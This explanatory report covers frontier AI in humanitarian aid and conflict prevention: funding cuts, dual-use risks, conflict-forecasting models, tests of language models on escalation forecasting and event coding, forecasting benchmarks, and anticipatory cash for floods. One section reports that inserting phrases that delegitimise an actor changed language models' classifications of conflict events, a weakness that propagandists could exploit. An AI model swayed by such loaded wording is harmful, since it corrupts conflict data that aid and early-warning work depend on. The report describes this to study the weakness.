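# Frontier AI in crisis coordination, humanitarian aid and conflict prevention: opportunities and risks

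## What is frontier AI, and where could it help in a crisis?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A system at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. For crisis work, being general-purpose matters most, because the same system can translate an interview, write a computer program, summarise four hundred field reports and draft a letter to a minister without being rebuilt for each task.

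These systems are built around a language model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and can answer questions and reason in language. It can also act by using tools, which are anything it can operate by writing a command, such as a search engine, a database or an email account. An AI agent is a language model that has tools and a goal and works through many steps without asking a person at each one. If asked about flood damage in a district, a chatbot replies with an answer, while an agent might fetch satellite images, run a program to compare them, look up how many people live in each village and write to the district office for the missing figures.

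Aid agencies have used simpler forms of AI for years. An analyst collects past records of rainfall, grain prices and hunger, fits a formula that links them, and enters new figures every month. This kind of narrow statistical model produces only one kind of number and cannot interpret news reports, but its makers can check it against past years and learn roughly where it fails. Wilton Park's *The risks and opportunities of AI on humanitarian action* (2024), the report of a conference in Britain, gives these examples of AI in aid: predicting natural disasters, displacement, famine and air strikes, identifying crop pests, and running chatbots for people in need. Narrow models can do all of these except run the chatbots. General systems are now taking over specialised functions, and Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the company OpenAI, see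 the boundary between general and narrow systems blurring. The distinction still matters when someone reports that "AI" worked in the field, because the system may have been a narrow model, whose success doesn't show how well a language model would do there.

### Who does what in a crisis

The government of the affected country is formally responsible for leading the response. It runs the weather service, the hospitals and the army, and it decides whether foreign aid workers may enter. Outside organisations play a larger role when the government cannot cope or is itself a party to the fighting. The UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) draws up plans with the other organisations in each country, adds up the cost and appeals to donors, most of them governments. Other UN agencies carry out the work or pay partners to do it. The World Food Programme brings food, the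 refugee agency UNHCR registers and shelters people who have fled, and the World Health Organization leads on health.

The Red Cross and Red Crescent are separate from the UN. Almost every country has a national society, whose volunteers are often first on the scene of a flood. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in Geneva, works in wars, where it visits prisoners and passes messages between enemies. Charities also respond to crises, and a few are huge but most are small. According to Wilton Park's report, more than 12,000 organisations respond to crises. About 2,000 take part in the UN's plan for 2026, and 60 per cent of those are local, according to Africanews' *UN warns war costing “$1 billion a day” as humanitarian crises deepen* (2026).

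All of them say they follow the principles of humanity, neutrality, impartiality and independence. These principles have practical value because an armed group is more likely to let a convoy through if it believes the drivers are not working for the other side.

Mediators try to get the parties to stop fighting, and they often have to negotiate passage for aid convoys as well. They may be UN envoys, diplomats from a third country, or staff of private bodies such as CMI, a Finnish peace organisation.

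### One imagined crisis, from first warning to ceasefire

Suppose the rains fail for a second year in the north of a country. In March, herders drive their cattle south earlier than usual, and farmers there start to guard their wells. Signs of these changes appear in local radio, market prices and conflict event data (dated, located records of violence and protest), in four or five languages. An AI system could analyze these sources every day and estimate the chance of serious violence by June. This is early warning, a forecast or alert meant to arrive before violence or disaster, in time to act.

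Aid workers use the term "anticipatory action" for aid that is triggered by a forecast. For example, donors and agencies might agree on a threshold for the harvest forecast a year ahead. If the forecast falls below it in May, farming families receive cash before they sell their tools. A narrow model can produce the forecast. A language model might help draft the rules beforehand and later explain to a district official why one valley got money and the next did not.

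Suppose a militia burns a market town and 60,000 people flee. Aid workers need to know where they are and what they lack. AI could pick out burnt roofs and new tents on satellite images, sort thousands of text messages by urgency, translate between a nurse and a patient, and revise the delivery plan when a bridge collapses. It could also tell families by phone which clinic is open.

A mediator arriving in September needs to know what each faction has demanded before, which commanders obey whom, and why the last two agreements failed. A model could draft a brief on this overnight, group the views of ten thousand villagers who will never take part in the talks, and suggest six wordings for the clause on the wells. Giovanardi (2025), in *AI in peacebuilding and mediation*, sees AI changing much the same range of work, from early warning to dialogue, inclusion and analysis. After the ceasefire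 in November, monitors could use AI to sift reports of violations.

Software does not secure access to people in a crisis, and a better delivery plan does little for those whom a militia or a ministry has cut off from aid. When Fletcher, OCHA's chief, released $160 million for twelve neglected crises in October 2026, he said that money alone would not be enough and that leaders had to open access. Five of the twelve were among ten places where he had called for urgent diplomacy to secure it, according to Global Issues' *‘Money alone won’t get us there’* (2026).

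### Less money, and a shorter list of people to help

Much of the recent interest in AI comes from a sharp fall in aid funding. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), humanitarian aid from the rich countries on its donor committee fell by 35.8 per cent in real terms in 2025, to $15.5 billion. Official aid of all kinds fell by 23.1 per cent, the largest yearly drop on record, and the United States accounted for three-quarters of that drop. These figures are preliminary, and detailed data are due in December 2026. Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026) uses a wider measure and reports a smaller drop in 2025, with international humanitarian funding down by 20 per cent that year and by almost a third since 2023.

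The UN responded by asking for less money. When it launched its 2026 appeal in December 2025, it counted 239 million people in need and sought $33 billion to help 135 million of them. It gave priority to 87 million of those 135 million, at a cost of $23 billion (Humanitarian Action, *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026*, 2025). Totals for all plans on Humanitarian Action (2026), the UN's website for its appeals, show how fast the system shrank.

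| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, up to 21 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in need | 323.4 million | 307.1 million | 252 million |
| People the plans aim to help | 197.9 million | 184.8 million | 142.8 million |
| Money requested | $49.4 billion | $45.5 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Money received | $24.9 billion | $16.0 billion | $6.8 billion |

Humanitarian Action's 2025 figures show that the money received fell by about 36 per cent in a year, close to the OECD's number. Its 2026 figures date from early in the year.

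The top row shows 70 million fewer people in need after two years, but the UN also changed how it counts, so the drop doesn't mean that 70 million people stopped needing help. Concern Worldwide US, a charity, describes two years of "boundary setting" with narrower definitions, followed in June 2025 by a "hyper-prioritized" plan for only the most life-threatening needs. Other counts show less improvement. The World Food Programme still finds at least 266 million people in acute hunger and plans to assist 91 million of them in 2027, according to WAM's *WFP will require $12.1 billion to assist 91 million people in 2027* (2026).

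UNHCR has also lost staff, going from nearly 20,000 workers in 2024 to just under 12,000 now, according to Arab News' *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 billion in 2027* (2026). An agency that has lost so many workers will seriously consider any program that can read, translate and write. Participants at the Wilton Park conference hoped that AI would let aid workers do more with far fewer resources, but they also recalled earlier technologies that had raised the same hope and wasted money.

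*Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B* (Heilprin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the UN's partners had reached more than 40 million of the 87 million people and still needed over $8 billion. It also reports that the cuts were weakening the monitoring systems that show who needs help most. AI tools depend on those same surveys and records, so the funding shortage that makes AI attractive also takes away some of the data it needs.

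### What researchers have found so far

The broadest survey of the field is *Artificial Intelligence and Peacebuilding* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), an independent scientific body based in Switzerland. It is a systematic review, meaning that researchers used a set method to collect, sort and compare the existing literature. It covers peacebuilding, humanitarian response, AI ethics and technology governance, and identifies four promising uses of AI: early warning and forecasting, digital dialogue that lets more people take part, crisis mapping and relief, and efforts to calm hostility online.

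Sources differ on what the review's more than 600 works are. The Social Science Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Peacebuilding*, a notice about the review, describes them all as peer-reviewed studies. The panel's own press release, IPIE's *The Double-Edged Sword of AI in Peacebuilding* (2025), describes a mix of peer-reviewed articles, policy reports and case studies. That mix is good for finding out where people have tried AI. It is much weaker evidence of how well the tools worked, since a policy report may describe a project without measuring anything, and an agency has little reason to write up a failure.

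The panel seems to have recognised this gap, since one of its five recommendations is to fund evidence-based initiatives and publish data on failures as well as successes. Another is to support smaller language models that fit local conditions, because the places with the most conflict often have the least usable data. The other three concern human rights from the design stage, openness about tools with both peaceful and harmful uses, and partnerships between peacebuilders and technologists. The panel also warned that good tools can make a conflict worse where rumour and propaganda already dominate.

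The review appeared in September 2025, so it could not cover the frontier systems of 2026. The literature it drew on was also thin. In *AI for peace*, Giovanardi (2024) found that scholars had studied AI as a weapon far more systematically than AI for peace. Jankin, Perdomo and colleagues (2026) have since added case studies by practitioners in a report for the Folke Bernadotte Academy, Sweden's agency for peace and security work.

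### What the same abilities mean to states

In OpenAI's paper, Pruet and colleagues focus instead on national power. They identify three groups of frontier AI abilities relevant to statecraft: faster scientific discovery, better planning and coordination, and sharper situational awareness (the ability to perceive, understand and anticipate events). They then examine how these abilities could change relations between countries.

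Submarine detection is one example of how faster science could matter. Several nuclear powers rely on submarines that an enemy cannot find, since a hidden submarine can always strike back. If AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, the science in 2040 would be where planners had expected it to be in 2130. The newest American missile submarines would then face detectors that their designers had not anticipated.

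One account of planning uses the idea of a trap, a move that looks good at first but turns bad later, for example at the sixth decision. A planner has to see six steps ahead to avoid that trap. One side may therefore gain an advantage suddenly, when it becomes able to plan far enough ahead to avoid the usual traps. If AI improves gradually, a country that lags behind loses more by attacking its rival's AI programme than by waiting, but it has a stronger motive to strike first if a small lead could suddenly become decisive.

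Better situational awareness can calm a crisis, because a government with poor information may attack out of fear. It can also tempt a government to attack by making it feel sure of winning. Pruet and colleagues add that AI may expose secrets sooner, either by inferring a cabinet's decisions from public evidence or by rediscovering weapons physics from scratch.

The paper briefly describes the real benefits of improved diplomacy, quicker logistics and less dependence on scarce materials, but gives more space to the dangers. The experts the team interviewed spoke of cyberattacks, biological threats, less time to decide in a crisis, leaders who face few political consequences for going to war, and authoritarian governments that use AI to watch their people and silence dissent. None of them felt able to predict what would happen. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought that how well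 armed forces absorb AI would matter more than the technology itself, which is surely true of aid agencies as well.

The paper is best read as a list of questions from one perspective in the debate. OpenAI sells the systems being discussed. The eighteen people whom the team thanks for interviews come from American government, weapons laboratories, think tanks, universities and OpenAI, and none is an aid worker or professional mediator. Pruet and colleagues mostly avoid forecasts, and the speed-up in their submarine scenario is an assumption made for illustration.

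### Dual use

A technology is dual-use when the same capability serves both peaceful and military purposes. One example, from OpenAI's paper, is the marine chronometer, a clock that let merchant captains work out how far east or west they had sailed. European navies soon used it to reach shores that had been safe from them.

Almost every task in the imagined crisis also has a military or coercive use. A program that finds new tents on a satellite image, so that water trucks can reach them, can also find a rebel camp. A forecast of unrest in a town may be used to send a mediator or the riot police. Software that reroutes food around a broken bridge can also reroute ammunition, and a brief on what a faction's commanders want can help someone reconcile them, bribe them or split them.

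To turn a narrow model such as a crop-pest detector into a weapon, someone has to collect new data and retrain it, but a general-purpose system may need only a different instruction. A rule that permits "humanitarian AI" and restricts "military AI" is therefore hard to apply, because the same system could be either, depending on who uses it, on what data and for what purpose.

A hostile group could obtain the data even without the software. A register of where displaced families sleep helps aid workers deliver food, but it could also help the militia those families fled from find them. Participants at Wilton Park judged that a person's consent to share data is too little protection when hostile forces may end up holding it.

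## How well can AI forecast armed conflict?

Most forecasts of armed conflict start from conflict event data, the bulk of which comes from two collections. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) draws on news reports, charities and government sources. Its coders sort events into six categories: battles, violence against civilians, explosions, protests, riots, and "strategic developments" such as a truce or a mass arrest. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, in Sweden, counts deaths in organised violence and goes back to 1989. Both collections include only events that someone reported, and each record is roughly a line in a table, with a date, a place, the groups involved, the number of dead and a short description.

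To turn such records into a forecast, researchers often divide the map into squares about 55 kilometres wide at the equator and add up the deaths in each square for each month. They then compute features, the numbers a model uses as inputs, such as last month's deaths, the time since the last killing, deaths in neighbouring squares, distance to a border or national income. A model learns from past years how these features relate to what happened next. The simplest common model, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers then test the model on months after the training period, so that its predictions don't draw on data from later than the months being predicted.

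Computers began to do part of the coding in the 1990s, when the Kansas Event Data System started extracting who had done what to whom from news sentences. From 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, used similar software in the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which forecast rebellions, insurgencies and international crises in 29 Asia-Pacific countries for American commanders. Universities developed the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS). Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo openly publish its forecasts for each grid square in Africa and the Middle East, up to 36 months ahead, and other researchers treat it as the benchmark to beat.

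The best predictor in all this work is recent killing, which tends to be followed by more killing in the same place. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) gives a reason why richer data improve forecasts so little. Income and political institutions change slowly, and statisticians often measure them once a year or less, so they can help identify which countries are dangerous but are of little use for predicting the month in which violence will occur.

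### Precision, recall, F1 and the Brier score

Suppose a region has ten attacks in a year, and a forecaster raises eight alarms, of which four prove right. Precision is the share of alarms that prove right, here 0.5. Recall is the share of real events for which an alarm was given, here 0.4. Anyone can get perfect recall by raising the alarm every day, at the price of terrible precision, so researchers often combine the two into one number:

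F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is low whenever precision or recall is low. It doesn't count correct predictions of quiet months, and it weights missed attacks and false alarms equally, although most people in a threatened town would consider a missed attack worse.

F1 applies only to yes-or-no forecasts. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70 per cent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

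The Brier score can be misleading when events are rare. In von der Maase's data, violence occurred in about one square in 200 in a given month. A forecaster who always predicted a zero chance of violence everywhere would score about 0.005, close to a perfect 0, even though the forecasts would be useless.

### Models that learn patterns across space and time

Recent models are designed to extract more information from the record of past violence. von der Maase's HydraNet learns to predict the next monthly grid from the sequence of earlier ones. One part of the network slides small filters across each map to find local patterns, such as fighting that spreads along a border, while another tracks each square's history from month to month. Its only inputs are data on three kinds of deaths: those in fighting that involves a state, those in fighting between other armed groups, and those in one-sided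 attacks on civilians.

von der Maase compared it with the 2020 version of ViEWS over 36 months that neither had trained on. The main measure was average precision, which ranks all squares from most to least dangerous and rewards a model for putting the truly violent ones near the top. A random ranking would score about 0.005. For violence involving a state, assuming that nothing changes scored 0.13, ViEWS 0.272 and HydraNet 0.304. For fighting between non-state groups the gap was wider, 0.134 against 0.047 for ViEWS. HydraNet thus ranks places better, with far less data.

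HydraNet's probabilities are less accurate than those of ViEWS or the no-change rule, though. On state-based violence its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.009, against 0.005 for ViEWS and 0.007 for the no-change rule. This is probably because its training method puts extra weight on rare events. A user could therefore trust its list of the twenty most dangerous squares more than the probabilities it gives for them. Its forecasts also become less accurate further into the future, with average precision for state-based violence falling from about 0.6 early in the forecast to below 0.25 by the end of the third year.

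Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, forecasts fighting by looking for precedents. The model, ShapeFinder, represents the past twelve months of fighting in a zone as a three-dimensional shape, with two dimensions for the map and one for time. It then searches the records since 1989 for similar shapes, including ones that were larger, slower or pointed in another direction. To compare two shapes, it calculates how much work it would take to turn one into the other, as if each were a pile of earth. It groups the matches by what happened next and takes the most common outcome as its forecast. If two of three matches went the same way, that outcome gets a probability of two-thirds.

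For the border of Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, ViEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, and ShapeFinder forecast that many in 8 squares. The actual number of such squares was 7. Over four half-year periods in 2022 and 2023, ShapeFinder had the smaller error in 62 per cent of squares, though often only slightly. The comparison somewhat favours ShapeFinder, because ViEWS is tuned for forecasts of up to 36 months and ShapeFinder forecasts only six months ahead. ShapeFinder also has the advantage that users can check the precedents behind a forecast and decide whether a comparison with, say, Mali makes sense.

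ShapeFinder and ViEWS both forecast far too few deaths where deaths rose more than threefold. About 10 per cent of deaths came from outbreaks in places with no recent violence nearby, which ShapeFinder cannot forecast because it has no shape to match. Schincariol traces part of the problem to how researchers score their models. A model built to keep its average error small learns to forecast zero wherever there has been peace, because outbreaks there are so rare that predicting one would usually raise the error. Yet people most want warning of outbreaks, and Schincariol suggests a separate score with a large reward for catching them.

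### What language models make of a country's name

Unlike these systems, a language model can read newspapers, and it also retains a good deal about most countries from its training. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) tested how useful that retained knowledge is for forecasting conflict, and whether it is less useful for wars that the English-language press ignores.

Nemkova first compared news coverage with ACLED's records for 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 English-language articles per recorded event and Israel had 63.9, a 224-fold gap. Ukraine had the most articles, 1.1 million, but it also had 266,664 events, so its ratio was only 4.2. Seven countries had two articles per event or fewer: Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Myanmar, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. Four had more than ten, including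 Poland and Belarus, which had hardly any conflict to report.

The task was to predict whether deaths in the next 30 days would exceed 130 per cent of their recent level, so violence that continued at the same level did not count, however severe. Nemkova trained a logistic regression on the earliest 60 per cent of each country's months and tested all the models on the remaining 660 cases, of which 132 were escalations. The regression was not given the country's name. It used eleven features from the latest 30 days, including total deaths, the deadliest single event, and whether the last two weeks had been worse than the two before. The two language models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both from 2024, were given only the country's name and the dates.

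The regression reached an F1 of 0.402, Llama 0.374 and GPT-4o 0.333. Answering yes every time also scores 0.333.

In the little-covered countries, 53 of 210 cases were escalations. The regression's recall there was 0.641 and its precision 0.291, so it caught about 34 escalations, missed 19 and raised about 83 false alarms. The table gives the corresponding figures for the other methods.

| Little-covered countries | Caught, of 53 | Missed | False alarms, of 157 quiet cases | F1 |
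|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer yes | 53 | 0 | 157 | 0.403 |
| Answer yes if deaths are already rising | 21 | 32 | 42 | 0.362 |
| Logistic regression | 34 | 19 | 83 | 0.400 |
| Llama, country and date only | 53 | 0 | 157 | 0.403 |
| GPT-4o, country and date only | 32 | 21 | 113 | 0.323 |
| Llama with event counts | 21 | 32 | 49 | 0.342 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 8 | 45 | 35 | 0.167 |

Llama answered yes in all 210 cases. This gave it a slightly higher F1 score than the regression, although Nemkova reports in the abstract that the regression beat both language models in every group. The regression is still more useful because its answers vary with events, though only weakly. An escalation followed 29 per cent of the time when the regression predicted one, and about 20 per cent of the time when it did not. That difference is a weak basis for moving a convoy or a mediator.

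GPT-4o made the opposite mistake in the four heavily covered countries. It answered no in all 120 cases and missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. The regression predicted all five but also raised about 17 false alarms. Five events are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits Nemkova's reading that the models were sorting countries into violent and calm ones instead of forecasting.

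In a second run, Nemkova added the number of ACLED events in each of three earlier months to the prompt. With these counts, Llama's F1 fell from 0.374 to 0.252 and GPT-4o's from 0.333 to 0.168. GPT-4o did improve on Myanmar, where it had answered yes all 30 times without the counts. With them, it identified all three escalations and raised only two false alarms. For the Democratic Republic of Congo, neither model identified any of the seven escalations when given the counts.

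Both runs are limited as evidence about using language models for early warning. The first mostly measured memory. Given only "Somalia" and a date, a model has little to go on except the country's reputation, so the constant answers come partly from the test's design. The second run is stronger evidence against the models, but it gave the regression an advantage. The models got only three numbers, which covered events but not deaths and came from the months before the 30 days used for the regression's features. They also had to judge whether deaths would exceed a recent level without being told what that level was. Nemkova acknowledges that better evidence, worked examples or a search tool might change the result, and did not test newer models or ones trained to reason at length.

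Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, gave the same two models much more information: conflict statistics, economic indicators, the outputs of two conventional forecasting models and a rating of each source. The scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the test set was different, with 310 cases from five countries and a 14-day forecast. When asked once, Llama had an F1 score of 0.278. The model then had to name what made the case uncertain, such as conflicting sources, and the program gave it a matching instruction, such as to weigh the sources one by one. This raised F1 to 0.379 and recall from 0.385 to 0.677, while simply asking the model to reflect produced almost no improvement.

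The improvement is real but starts from a low base. With 65 escalations in 310 cases, answering yes every time would score 0.35. But after a statistical correction of the model's stated confidence, every version had a Brier score of about 0.166, the same as a forecaster would get by giving every case a 21 per cent chance of escalation.

### Can language models supply the data?

A language model could also help by reading reports and coding the events that other models use to make forecasts. Human coders are slow and expensive, and the aid cuts have made such data scarcer. Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, using ACLED records of 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon, half of them involving state forces. The models had to put each event description into one of ACLED's six categories.

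Four general models matched ACLED on 65 to 79 per cent of the Nigerian events and 62 to 70 per cent of the Cameroonian ones. Two models that Muki and Owolabi had trained further on 81,104 African events reached 94 to 97 per cent. Some of that gain must come from learning ACLED's conventions, since ACLED supplied both the training data and the test data.

Google's Gemma labelled 18 per cent of battles between armed groups as violence against civilians and never made the reverse mistake. This kind of error records a firefight as an atrocity, and if it enters a database, a forecasting model trained on that data will learn from it. When Muki and Owolabi inserted phrases that made an actor sound illegitimate, the general models changed their classification in up to 67 per cent of cases in Cameroon and 34 per cent in Nigeria. Anyone who writes press releases for an army or a rebel group could exploit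 this by using similar phrases.

Extra training nearly removed the models' sensitivity to wording and balanced the two kinds of error, but it did not remove a bias between actors. In Nigeria the models treated state forces as legitimate fighters 36.5 per cent more often than non-state groups in the same tactical situation. Muki and Owolabi conclude that nobody should use such models without human supervision. They tested small models, with three to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which they chose because these are quick and cheap to run. A frontier system would probably classify more accurately, but it might not be fairer between a government and its enemies, because the specialised models were very accurate and still biased.

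### Level with the superforecasters

Results from general forecasting look very different. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so no AI system can have memorised the answers. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Some of its questions come automatically from databases, including ACLED and sources of share prices and economic statistics. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet or vote on events.

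Several AI systems matched superforecasters in July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's system ranked highest, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On database questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary table.

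"Level" here means that the Institute could not detect a difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed 41 per cent of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, the figure was about 15 per cent. These results do not establish that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The Institute adds that the ranges of uncertainty overlap considerably and that more answers could change the ranking. Its largest caveat is that it last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how the superforecasters would have done on questions they never saw, and that estimate becomes less reliable every month. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but does not seem to have published results from it yet.

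Good Judgment, a company that sells the work of superforecasters and so has a stake in the matter, objected at once in *Not So Fast*. It argues that the human baseline comes from individuals in July 2024 who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally argue in teams and revise as news comes in. It also objects that few of the questions resembled the novel geopolitical problems that governments bring to the company. Two of the market questions were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company also suspects copying of market prices, because forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

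The complaint about the old baseline is now much weaker, because Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs contests against people who are forecasting now. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that in September an AI won the site's open seasonal cup for the first time. It also notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the cup looks only four months ahead.

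The concern that AI systems copy market prices is harder to dismiss. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis on a forecasting forum, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price it started from, after allowing for luck across so many attempts. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close, so the finding counts against both. This matters a great deal for forecasting conflict, because a system that relies on market prices would have none to use where there is no actively traded market, as with violence in a single district of South Sudan.

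Good Judgment's strongest objection is to the benchmark's choice of questions. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recounts that, even before the July results, superforecasters surveyed by the Institute had warned that the benchmark favours subjects rich in data. Their median guess for when AI would beat the benchmark was 2028, so they underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

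### How both sets of results can be true

Nemkova's results don't show how well a system like Cassi's would forecast conflict in Somalia. Nemkova asked a 2024 model one question, once, and the model could not look anything up. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent reports, filters out irrelevant or outdated ones, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

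ForecastBench doesn't show that current systems can forecast conflict well either. Its ACLED questions come closest to testing this. Many entries now outrank the superforecasters on database questions, which is encouraging because those questions require the use of past frequencies, where Llama and GPT-4o failed. But the July results combine the ACLED questions with questions about share prices and interest rates, so a system could rank highly because it forecasts the economy well and still forecast conflict poorly.

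ForecastBench compares AI with people, whereas Nemkova compared it with a regression on eleven features. Superforecasters did not take Nemkova's test, so it is unclear whether an AI that forecasts as well as they do would beat the regression.

Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. ForecastBench uses a version of the Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities, while F1 rewards correct alarms. In a country where one month in five brings an escalation, a forecaster who answers 20 per cent every month gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every month. But if an alarm requires a probability above 50 per cent, the same forecaster never raises one and gets an F1 of zero. A system can therefore be well calibrated on average and still give no indication of which months will bring an escalation.

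A search tool helps only if someone has published relevant news, and judging by Nemkova's ratios, it will probably help least where early warning is scarcest. Language models can read local-language sources that the ratios leave out, which may close some of the gap. A fair test would give a 2026 system both a search tool and the regression's features, compare it with the regression, and report scores separately for little-covered and heavily covered countries, as Nemkova recommends. Until someone has done that, an early-warning office has no good reason to switch off its regression. The regression costs almost nothing to run, and analysts should start with the cases where it and the language model disagree.

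Opinions differ on how much more AI forecasting can improve. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because much of what happens is chance and good forecasters are already near the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog essay from July 2026, discusses their prediction and expects another year or two of results to settle it. AI is now tied with the best human forecasters, which is consistent with both views.

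People who try to prevent wars also need conditional forecasts, which these contests barely test. A mediator, for example, wants to know how the risk would change if the peacekeepers left in May or if the government opened a road. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tried them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed for it thought that AI was still worse at such questions than the best superforecasters, but expected it to improve gradually as AI gets smarter.

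Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead readers about cause and effect. If peacekeepers leave a district because it has calmed down, their departure will be correlated with less violence without having caused it. To test whether AI systems can distinguish correlation from causation, the Institute is having them forecast a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

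## When does a warning lead to action in time?

Often nobody acts on a forecast. The office that receives it may have no agreed level of risk at which it must respond, or no money it can spend before a disaster happens. Officials may not believe the warning, or may believe it but keep quiet because raising a public alarm could start a bank run or get them fired. A more accurate model might reduce the disbelief, but it does little about the other problems.

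### A rule for acting on a warning

Acting early makes sense when

p × L × s > C

Here p is the probability of the event, L is the loss if it happens and nobody has prepared, s is the share of that loss that early action avoids, and C is the cost of acting. Suppose an attack on a market town would destroy $1 million worth of grain and cattle, and moving them out beforehand would save 40 per cent of that, or $400,000. If only 29.1 per cent of alarms are correct, moving them saves an average of $116,400 per alarm and is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

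Nemkova's regression reached a precision of 0.291 in the little-covered countries, or about 2.4 false alarms for every true one. An office that knows nothing beyond the alarm should use that precision as p. Early action in these countries then pays only if it saves more than about 3.4 times its cost (1 ÷ 0.291) when the alarm is true, because the savings must also cover the cost of acting on false alarms.

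Even without an alarm, the risk in those countries was about 20 per cent, which puts the threshold at about 4.9 times the cost. A measure that saves more than that is worth taking every month, and one that saves less than 3.4 times its cost is never worth taking. The alarm changes the right decision only for measures in between, so a forecast this weak mostly supports permanent precautions. Knowing the country makes a bigger difference than the alarm does. Escalations followed in 10 of Burkina Faso's 30 test cases and 3 of Myanmar's 30, which gives thresholds of 3 and 10 times the cost.

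The rule is too strict when the aid would still do some good in a false alarm. A poor family that receives cash before a flood that never comes will still spend it on food. If aid in a false alarm is worth 80 per cent of its cost, the threshold at a precision of 0.291 drops from 3.4 to about 1.5. Digging trenches or evacuating a town brings no such benefit if the alarm is false.

As the event approaches, the forecast usually becomes more certain, so p rises, but less time remains to act, so s falls. A family that could walk its goats to high ground with five days' notice may lose them if it has only five hours. An agency that waits for certainty can therefore be too late to do anything useful.

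### Cash before the flood

Anticipatory action avoids much of this delay because the people involved agree on what to do before the season starts. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts as a forecast-based trigger, a plan that everyone has agreed on, and money already set aside. The paper evaluates a UN trial that used two triggers during the July 2020 floods along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh.

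The first trigger required a better-than-even chance, forecast ten days ahead, that the flow at one gauging station would stay above its once-in-five-years level for three days. The forecasts met that condition on 4 July, and World Food Programme staff began phoning households to check their details, but no cash was paid yet. The second trigger required a forecast, five days ahead, that the water would rise at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger mark of 19.5 metres. The forecast met that condition on 11 July, and the first payments went out on 14 July from a UN emergency fund. In the severe flood of 2019, cash from the same fund had arrived 100 days after the peak. The two steps fit the rule well, because a doubtful forecast can justify the cost of phone calls but not of cash payments.

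Each household received 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks' food. That was about $53, according to *Effects of anticipatory humanitarian cash assistance to households forecasted to experience extreme flooding* (Kovalevski, 2023).

There was no time to randomise the payments. But the World Food Programme had contracted only one of Bangladesh's 16 mobile-payment companies, bKash, so households on the same lists without a working bKash account got nothing. These excluded households are a reasonable comparison group because accounts lapse for ordinary reasons, such as a new SIM card or six months without use. Pople and colleagues surveyed 6,803 households chosen for payment and 2,235 excluded ones by phone 10 to 12 weeks later.

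| Outcome | Households without the payment | Difference with the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Took any step to prepare for the flood | 53% | +6 points |
| Evacuated family members | 30% | +3 points |
| Evacuated livestock | 17% | +4 points |
| Children ate three meals on the day before the survey | 80% | +4 points |
| Animals that died in the last two months | 0.62 | −0.06 |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | +0.4 |

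Both the payment and these gains were modest. The largest effect was on hunger during the flood. Among households without the payment, 29 per cent said an adult had gone a whole day without eating, and paid households were 62 per cent less likely to say so. That result relies on what a smaller group remembered five months later. The payment made no clear difference to adults' diets at three months, to borrowing or to hours of paid work.

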